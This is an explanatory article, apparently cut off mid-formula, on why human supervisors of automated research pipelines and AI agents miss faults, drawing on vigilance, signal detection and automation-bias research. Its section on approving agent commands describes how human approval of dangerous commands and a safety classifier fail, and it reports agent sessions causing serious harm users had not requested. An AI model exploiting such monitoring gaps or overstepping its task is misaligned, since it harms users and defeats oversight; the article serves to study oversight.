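# Human supervision of automated scientific and computational workflows, and the loss of situation awareness

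## Supervising a process that runs itself

Much scientific work now runs without a person operating it. Computers clean and analyse data overnight, robots mix and heat samples, and AI agents (systems built on a language model that plan and carry out steps with tools to reach a given goal) write and run their own analysis code. A person still checks the results and is responsible for them. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated process, watches it and intervenes, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. Research on supervisory control developed around aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, and many of the ideas about why supervisors fail come from those industries.

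Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug shortens hospital stays. At six in the evening she starts a run on 4,000 patient records from five hospitals. The program merges the hospitals' files, removes duplicates, fits a statistical model and draws the figures. At eight the next morning she finds a table of results, a plot and a message that the run finished without errors. The estimate looks reasonable, but she was asleep while the program ran, and she now has to decide whether the estimate can go into a paper.

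### The supervisor's tasks

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, compares supervisory control to managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize what happened for the manager. In an automated system, a computer does both of the staff's jobs. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop, described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five tasks: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn.

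Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. For the overnight analysis, the researcher chooses the question, the records to include, the statistical model and the conditions for abandoning the run. Instructing means turning the plan into code and settings. Monitoring means watching normal operation and making small adjustments, though here the researcher only glances at the progress bar before bed and checks the log in the morning. Intervening means interrupting the automatic process, for instance by stopping the run when the merge loses records, fixing the merge and starting again. Learning means carrying lessons from the run into the next plan, such as a rule that the program must count the records after every merge.

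In Sheridan's scheme, these tasks feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring leads to small adjustments at very short intervals, interventions lead to new instructions at longer ones, and learning changes planning most slowly. An overnight run disturbs this pattern because the researcher, unlike a plant operator who monitors minute by minute, monitors only once, after the run has ended and only the finished product is left to examine. *Automation*, a short undated statement by Sheridan, lists six functions and puts the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis deserves its own place in research work because finding out why a number is wrong can take far longer than correcting it.

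Sheridan and Hennessy also distinguish a strict sense of the term from a broader one. In the strict sense, the computer reads new information from the process and acts on it with only blanket authorisation from the person. In the broader sense, the computer may only expand a command into many detailed actions, without feedback on their results. Because the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, they may be unable to tell which is happening. For example, a program may produce a tidy table whether it found and repaired a bad merge or never checked for one.

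No supervisor can follow every event in such a system, so Sheridan and Hennessy want the system to supply exactly the information a decision needs, in the most understandable form. They also want it to draw attention to failures and to suggest possible responses, or at least set out their likely results. A message that reports only that the run has finished does very little of this.

### How much the machine does

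"Automated" covers many arrangements, and the supervisor's job varies with them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages that a designer can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the overnight run, software might collect the files from the five hospitals (gathering), flag patients with implausibly long stays (analysing), decide to exclude those patients (choosing) and delete their records before fitting the model (carrying out).

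Each stage can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. At a low level of automation, the program lists the options for handling implausible records and waits for the researcher to choose. At a higher level, it selects an option and proceeds unless the researcher objects. At the highest level, it decides alone. The level can differ between stages, so a researcher might automate data collection fully but choose the model entirely by hand.

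Stages and levels together determine the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does. The degree rises when the machine is given more authority at one stage or extended to a later stage. This gives only a ranking, and some tools can't be ranked against each other. For example, there is no agreed way to tell whether a tool that fully automates data collection and leaves everything else to the researcher has a higher degree of automation than one that only offers weak suggestions about which statistical test to run. Where a ranking is possible, it is useful because experiments link higher degrees of automation to better routine performance but worse performance after a failure. This drawback is most likely to appear once the machine starts choosing actions.

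### Situation awareness

The researcher can judge the morning's result only if she knows enough about the run. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening in a process, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Mica Endsley proposed these three levels, and most of the field has adopted them, although researchers measure situation awareness in very different ways.

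Suppose 4,000 records went into the overnight merge and 2,900 came out. Perception, the lowest level, is noticing the 2,900 in the log. Comprehension is realising that the 1,100 missing records all come from one hospital, and that the program failed to match them because that hospital writes its patient numbers with a leading zero. Projection is anticipating that the estimate of the drug's effect will probably be off, because that hospital treats the most severe cases, and that a second analysis due to start at noon will use the same damaged file. A researcher can reach one level without the next. Many people would notice the 2,900 but take it for the number of patients left after removing duplicates.

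A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer follow a process closely enough to detect a failure or take over quickly. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) attributes out-of-the-loop accidents to a loss of situation awareness, caused by poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and a loss of mental engagement with the task. It cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) uses the phrase more broadly, for all the difficulties that appear when people who used to perform a task become its supervisors, including over-reliance and poorer decisions. It adds that the mental deficits behind these difficulties remain unclear after decades of research.

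### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of why automation produces this state. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that removing people from the routine work makes their remaining work harder. The paper appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, the finding that operator errors had contributed to that accident led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing people from such systems.

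The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible, leaving them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Those remaining tasks are to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, Bainbridge observes, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge calls checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The plant's owners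 installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, using the same human judgement that the designers considered inadequate.

Taking over a process requires practised skill and up-to-date knowledge of its state. An experienced operator moves a chemical process to a new level with a few actions and the output settles smoothly, whereas a beginner makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant's current state also takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the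 process was doing, but an operator who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Automation ends both the daily practice that maintained the operator's skill and the continuous involvement that kept their knowledge current. The operator then has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

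This reasoning draws on industrial experience and a modest number of studies, and parts of it apply better than others to research computing. Quick takeover matters less there because most data analyses can stop without harm, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap. The points about monitoring and knowledge apply more strongly. Someone who writes and runs twelve steps by hand learns along the way how many records each step dropped and which variable looked strange. When the steps run automatically overnight, the person who opens the finished output in the morning has to reconstruct all of that, and a plausible table gives them no reason to do so.

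Later writers have mostly found that the argument still holds. Strauch reviewed more than three decades of research and accident investigations and judged the ironies unresolved. Endsley restates the central one as an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to have the critical information and be able to take control. Endsley considers Bainbridge's warnings fully applicable to artificial intelligence, and adds that systems that learn from data follow no rules a person can read and may change over time, so a supervisor's idea of how they behave can go out of date without warning.

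### Scripts, workflow managers, laboratories and agents

A workflow, or pipeline, is a chain of computing or laboratory steps in which each step's output is the next step's input. What a supervisor has to watch depends heavily on what runs the chain.

A fixed script runs the commands its author chose in advance, in the same order every time. If it drops a hospital whose ID starts with zeros tonight, it will do so again tomorrow, and one careful reading of the code can expose the fault for every run. Only the data and the computing environment change between runs, so the supervisor needs to watch those.

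Workflow managers coordinate many such steps, often across several computers. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a graph of tasks that the researcher must define completely before the run begins, with arrows showing which step needs which output. The manager tracks these dependencies and handles failures, for example by restarting a step that crashed, which spares the supervisor a good deal of tedious watching. But a step can complete with the wrong content, as when a merge loses 1,100 patients and exits normally.

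In an automated laboratory, robots and instruments carry out the steps on physical material. Shin and colleagues point to irreplaceable samples, expensive equipment and experiments that nobody can reverse. The supervisor must therefore watch the state of the materials and machines as well as the data, and may have limited time to intervene. Unlike an analysis of a file, which a researcher can rerun, a unique sample that a furnace has overheated cannot be restored, so Bainbridge's worries about sudden takeover apply fully. The laboratory's controller may follow a fixed protocol or may itself be an AI agent, in which case the supervisor faces the problems of overseeing an agent as well as those of the physical laboratory.

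With an agent, the method itself can change. Shin and colleagues model every workflow as a machine that moves between states. In a static workflow, a fixed rule δ: S × Σ → S determines the next state from the current state (in S) and the latest input (in Σ). At the far end of their scale, an operator Ω produces a new machine, M′ = Ω(M, C, G), from the old machine M, the context C and the goals G, and it can redefine the steps and even the goals. Checking a static workflow in advance is tractable, but checking this most general kind of system is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can determine how it will behave. An agent with one dataset and a handful of tools is much easier to bound, but the supervisor still can't assume that an earlier check of the method covers the current run.

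To measure how far agents' methods diverge, Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data for one US stock fund and asked each to test the same six hypotheses independently. The agents picked different methods, each with support in the research literature. When estimating how trading volume had changed, some counted dollars and others counted shares, and this choice accounted for 95% of the variation in their answers. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points of annual growth, but at most 0.25 points among agents that had made the same choice. Much of the disagreement across the study was between agents running on two different versions of the underlying language model, so a researcher who reruns one model should expect less variation than this.

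The differences can change the conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which varied both the model and the wording of the instructions, independent runs frequently reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Reading the final report may not reveal that another run would have concluded the opposite. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents assigned different personas reached divergent, often opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 78% of the reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Because the personas were meant to produce disagreement, the study does not measure how often ordinary runs would conflict. It does suggest that a supervisor who wants to know why an agent reached its answer has to look at the trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and messages during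 the run.

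## Why watchers miss rare failures

The trace of one overnight agent run can contain hundreds of steps, nearly all of them sound. Anyone reading the trace or watching the agent live is looking for a few faults among many normal events. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the Second World War and have found that people detect fewer signals the longer they watch, and miss a larger share of them when they are rare.

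### Mackworth's clock

Radar operators on British patrol aircraft spent long wartime flights over the Bay of Biscay watching for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a laboratory version of the job (described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Observers spent two hours watching a thin line move in regular jumps, like a clock hand, against a plain white background, and had to report its occasional double jumps.

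People detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on team workload, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly afterwards. It adds that in many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

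Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent this decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so laboratories whose main safeguard is an instruction to check the log carefully have reason to worry.

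People also detect fewer signals when normal events arrive quickly, and their detection usually declines more over time. Both effects persist in experiments that hold the proportion of signals constant. An agent that acts every few seconds is therefore harder to watch than a furnace that changes state twice an hour, even if both go wrong equally often per step.

Mackworth's signals were lost if nobody noticed them at once. Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent, who reviewed the evidence in 1971, expected no decline in detection when signals stay in view. This limits how far the clock experiments apply to research computing. A researcher watching an agent's commands scroll past is in much the same position as the radar operators, but if she opens the log the next morning, the line showing 2,900 merged records will still be there.

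Vigilance experiments also tend to present many signals, often around 30 an hour, whereas a good automated system may go months between failures. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested whether people would catch a failure that happened only once. One group used a flight simulator to steer, manage fuel and monitor the engine automation. A second group only monitored the engine automation, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. Each session lasted 30 minutes.

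People doing all three flight tasks at once were worse at catching the single automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines manually. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the last ten. Detection also declined among people doing a simple vigilance task, but not among those who only monitored the engines, a task of intermediate complexity.

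### Exhaustion or boredom

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. On one account, the effort of repeatedly telling signals from normal events that look almost the same uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which performance declined more steeply when signals were harder to distinguish, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse.

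The rival explanation is that attention drifts away from a monotonous task, and the watcher either responds mindlessly or starts thinking about something else. As evidence for this, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people performed worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and others in which making a task more varied improved detection.

In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), Grier, Warm and colleagues tested the mindlessness idea by measuring how much mental work and stress people experienced during vigilance tasks. Someone who has mentally withdrawn from a task should find it easy. They concluded that exhausted attention was the better explanation. The test is not decisive, because forcing oneself to attend to something boring is also tiring, so a high effort rating does not show that the discrimination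 itself caused the fatigue.

Evidence for mind wandering, meaning thoughts unrelated to the task, has grown since then. Researchers usually measure it by interrupting people at intervals and asking what they were thinking about. Zanesco, Denkova and Jha (2025), in *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance*, pooled almost half a million such answers from more than 10,000 people and found that minds wander more as a task goes on. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, followed 310 undergraduates through a ten-minute attention task and found that performance fell as wandering increased. These results do not show whether tired watchers give up and daydream, or whether daydreaming makes watchers miss signals even when they are not tired.

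In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 people watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles and stepped in when it chose the wrong side. About every two minutes, they answered a questionnaire about where their attention had been. They reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of answers during the first ten minutes of a session and 47% during the last ten. The autopilot erred at 40% of the obstacles in one session and 7% in the other, with no detectable difference in how often people reported unrelated thoughts. People's minds seem to wander even when a system plainly needs watching, so mind wandering differs from the reduced checking that comes with trust. With only 16 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

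In a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, pilots tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight when higher levels of automation flew airline-style approaches without any input from them. The study, which Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) review in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, gives reason to doubt that automation will free supervisors to think ahead, as designers often hope.

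Newer theories try to combine the two accounts. In the resource-control theory, the watcher's mental resources stay constant, but control over them weakens, and more of them go to mind wandering, which is the mind's default. Opportunity-cost theories hold that people continually weigh the task against other things they could be thinking about, and that when nothing happens on the screen, they choose the other things more and more often. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), introducing a collection of new studies in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the fall in performance. A pure exhaustion theory has trouble explaining this result, since interest should not restore depleted resources. Lupiáñez and colleagues nonetheless conclude that no single theory covers all the evidence.

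The accounts imply the same advice about breaks for supervisors but opposite advice about workload. If watchers are exhausted, an easier task should help, and if they are bored, it should make things worse. One experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite found a decline at low and high mental load but none at an intermediate load, which resembles Molloy and Parasuraman's result. Later work has not always reproduced it, so designers still have to find the right workload by trial and error.

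### Rare targets

Rarity, as well as time pressure and fatigue, can make people miss things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target and varied how often a target was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Each picture stayed on the screen until the searcher moved on, so nobody missed a target because it had disappeared. This makes the finding more relevant than Mackworth's to a researcher reading a finished log.

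In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workflow of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. They spread the additions over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The practice missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

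The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient's care depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this, if anything, should have made them less careful, which would have reduced the effect the study found. The researchers could not vary rarity alone in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

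Rarity also seems to affect detection separately for each type of target. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a search game in which players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A researcher might see crashed jobs every week and catch them reliably, but encounter a merge that silently drops all of one hospital's data only once in five years. Her experience with crashed jobs would do little to prepare her to notice the faulty merge.

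Some misses are easier to fix than these figures suggest. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses, which searchers corrected when they could change their last answer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which rarity did not increase misses, possibly because the targets were fairly easy to see. But according to the 2026 paper *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, rarity has increased misses among radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and most attempts to reduce this effect have had little success.

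### The threshold for raising an alarm

Signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets put forward in 1954, explains why even a perfectly attentive watcher should miss more faults when faults are rare. Suppose the watcher's impression of how wrong each step looks is a number, x. For normal steps, x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty steps, the curve has the same shape but a higher average, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures the watcher's sensitivity. Faults would look exactly like normal steps if d′ were 0, while at d′ = 2 most faults look worse than most normal steps, but the curves still overlap.

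Because of the overlap, the watcher needs a decision criterion, the value of x above which they raise an alarm. A lower criterion catches more faults but produces more false alarms. Sensitivity depends on how well the watcher can tell the two kinds of step apart, and the criterion depends on how much evidence they require before raising an alarm.

The best criterion depends on the odds and the stakes. An alarm is worth raising when the probability that the step is faulty, times the cost of missing a fault, exceeds the probability that it is normal, times the cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as raising an alarm when the watcher's impression is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty step as from a normal one, where

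β = [P(normal)/P(fault)] × [cost of false alarm/cost of miss].

The formula gives correct responses a value of zero, so only errors count. With the bell curves described above, the ideal criterion is x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

If half of all steps are faulty, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, a watcher with d′ = 2 has a β of 1 and a criterion of 1, midway between the curves. The watcher catches 84% of faults and raises a false alarm on 16% of normal steps. If only 1% of steps are faulty, β rises to 99 and the criterion moves to about 3.3. With the same eyesight and knowledge, the watcher now catches about 10% of faults.

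| Share of steps that are faulty | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Faults caught | False alarms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% (421 of 500) | 79 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% (1 of 10) | 0.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 84% (8 of 10) | 157 |

A detection rate of 10% follows from treating misses and false alarms as equally bad, and doesn't imply negligence. Over 1,000 steps, the strict watcher makes about 9.5 errors, nearly all of them misses, while keeping the old criterion would produce about 159, nearly all of them false alarms. Someone who approved every step without looking would make 10 errors, so if both kinds count equally, close attention prevents about half an error per 1,000 steps.

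In research, a missed fault and a false alarm are rarely equally serious. Checking a step that turns out to be fine might take ten minutes, while a missed fault can lead to a false published result. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β returns to 1 and detection to 84%, but 1,000 steps now yield about 8 true alarms and 157 false ones. Only one alarm in 20 is real, and at ten minutes each the false ones take about 26 hours to investigate. A supervisor who starts with this criterion will be under constant pressure to flag fewer steps.

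Raising sensitivity improves this trade-off. Suppose a clearer display or better knowledge of the data raised d′ from 2 to 3. With a 1% fault rate, a watcher who weighs misses and false alarms equally would then catch about 49% of faults instead of 10%, and would raise roughly one false alarm per 1,000 steps.

Real watchers follow the theory only roughly. In the clinic, Evans and colleagues' radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases. An ideal watcher who counted both errors equally would have flagged far fewer, so the radiologists evidently treated a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm. They wrongly flagged 27% in the laboratory, but the difference could be due to chance. Applying the bell-curve formula to their error rates gives a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. By this rough calculation, a stricter criterion explains some of the extra misses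 in the clinic, but the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes such a change in baggage screening, where people look directly at fewer objects per bag when threats are rare.

### Sensitivity or criterion

The same theory allows two explanations for the vigilance decrement, and researchers have argued over them since 1963. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers become more reluctant to report a signal over time, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that watchers become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

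Watchers might grow more reluctant to report signals because they often start an experiment expecting more signals than it contains. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer and miss more real ones. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, in which this adjustment accounted for much of the decline. On this view, part of the vigilance decrement occurs because watchers learn the base rate and move towards the strict criterion of the 1% example.

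A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that measured sensitivity fell over time in most of 138 experimental conditions, which suggested that watchers miss more signals because they become less able to detect them. Critics later identified a flaw in the usual measurements. Many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms even at the start, so when watchers become more cautious about reporting a signal, only their hits drop. The standard formulas then show a loss of sensitivity even if there was none.

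Recent work varies signal strength to distinguish a strict criterion from lapses of attention. A watcher with a strict criterion misses weak signals but still reports obvious ones, whereas one whose attention has lapsed misses both. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and colleagues, 2026) used this method and found changes in bias, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. An earlier experiment by McCarley and Yamani had also found a loss of sensitivity, so the question remains open, although the evidence now leans towards stricter criteria and lapses.

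Reminding a supervisor of the consequences of a miss might loosen a criterion that has become too strict, but it cannot help during a lapse, when the supervisor isn't taking in the screen at all. The size of the problem also varies with the task. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* reports that lapses increased during a monitoring task that required thought rather than fine perception, but with only modest effects on people's answers. Checking analysis output is closer to that task than to watching the hand of Mackworth's clock, so performance may decline less over an hour of reading results.

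### Approving an agent's commands

Many AI agents need a person's permission before they take an action, which has created a new monitoring job. Each approval prompt shows a command, such as one that deletes a folder or uploads a file, for the person to approve or reject. A long session can produce dozens of prompts, and most of the commands are harmless. People miss the most problems when normal events are frequent and problems are rare, as they are here.

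Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that measured this result for Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

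Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate did not change with session length. The classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved in 800 cases, and the reverse happened in only six, so 110 commands got past both.

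Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been working faster, or on tasks that generated more routine commands. The article does not report whether the command's position in the session was random. The vigilance research would predict such a decline, but the experiment can't separate the effects of fatigue, mind wandering and a learned expectation that every prompt is safe.

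Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the testers' d′ or tell how many failed to recognise the danger and how many clicked before reading. The distinction matters for improving on 13.6%, because training might help people who don't recognise a dangerous command but would do little for those who never read it.

Figures from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for upcoming work. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

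The 97% approval rate for commands is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. If nearly all commands are safe, a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and the ideal watcher in the 1% example would stay silent on more than 99% of steps. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that the same users will object when a request gives them a real choice, which suggests they don't simply approve whatever the agent proposes. It doesn't show that they read plans 13 times as carefully as commands. Users can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and most plans probably give them more to disagree with than a command to list some files.

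Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The comparison was not controlled, so the people who had switched to the classifier may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions are also not typical.

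Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default. It also chose the dangerous commands, and the article doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. The classifier missed 11% of them in the experiment. In the earlier article, it missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes in that article that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

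The testers' situation probably lowered their detection rate. They were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and under signal detection theory a strict criterion is justified when a miss does little harm. They also knew less about the files than an owner would, which reduces sensitivity. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have raised their detection rate. A researcher guarding the only copy of her own data would probably catch more than 13.6%, but no one has measured how much more.

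The commands in the experiment were also easier to catch than most research faults, because the danger was visible in the text of the prompt. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A command that merges five hospitals' files and drops 1,100 patients from the result meets none of these criteria if the original files are intact, so the classifier would not block it, and a person reading the prompt would see an ordinary merge.

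## Why trusted automation is checked less

People who check for errors can miss them because they are tired or because errors are rare. A researcher may also miss the 1,100 lost patients because the program has run well for months and she no longer opens the log. Human-factors researchers disagree about whether this is a failing or a sensible use of her time. The answer depends on how much time a check takes and how often it finds a problem.

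### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. A researcher who never opens the merge log is complacent if the log was worth checking. If she opens it, sees a strange record count and accepts the result anyway because the program reported no errors, she shows automation bias.

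Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act on a problem because the machine did not report it. If the overnight program warns about duplicate records but not about failed matches, the researcher may see no warning and never compare the 4,000 records that went in with the 2,900 that came out. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect output. If the program labels 60 very long hospital stays as typing errors and recommends deleting them, she may do so even though the discharge letters show that the stays were real.

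Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measured both kinds of error for NASA in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges for events that needed a response. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

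Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, which they could have caught with a glance at the gauges or map. The aid still raised the overall score from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7, but someone who obeyed it blindly would have scored 88. The students corrected between five and six of its 12 failures but responded incorrectly to about five of the 88 events it had handled correctly, so their supervision added less than one correct response per 100.

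On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain this result. Students who rated it lower did make fewer errors, so trust had some influence, but a modest opinion of the aid was not enough to make people check it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment closer to data analysis, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to plant errors. Each person saw the table next to the figure, so accepting a wrong figure was an error of commission. People caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of numbers that broke the definitions in the instructions.

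Nobody in the experiment worked without suggestions, so the 31% may reflect confusion about the definitions more than deference to the AI. People sceptical of AI caught more of the errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Seeing three wrong figures in a row at the start did not make people better at catching later errors.

### Steady automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation less well when its reliability is constant. Forty people used a flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

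In the first experiment, reliability meant the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. It stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine kept changing. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

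The constant condition included poor automation as well as good, so a predictable system may lull people even when it is not especially good. Quality also matters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job manually. An overnight pipeline that runs the same code and ends with the same message every morning is close to the constant condition, and the person who receives its output usually has other work to do.

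*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, argues that complacency and automation bias both result from how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete, people attend to the ones they do by hand instead of the automated one. When an aid offers an answer, they attend to the answer and neglect other evidence. Because the automation is usually right, this rarely causes harm, and the habit strengthens. The review found both effects in experts as well as novices.

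Eye-tracking studies fit this account. According to Merritt and colleagues, people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But two attempts to prevent complacency by moving that display to the centre of the screen failed, so people can apparently have a display in front of them without attending to it. Users might likewise overlook the record count on a dashboard that places it directly above the results.

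### When a check is worth its cost

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people may be right to check a reliable system only rarely, because attention spent on a system that hardly ever fails is taken from tasks that need it. Someone who divides their attention optimally will check the reliable system only occasionally and so miss some of its failures. A missed failure therefore does not show that the person was complacent.

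A simple rule makes the objection precise. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > c,

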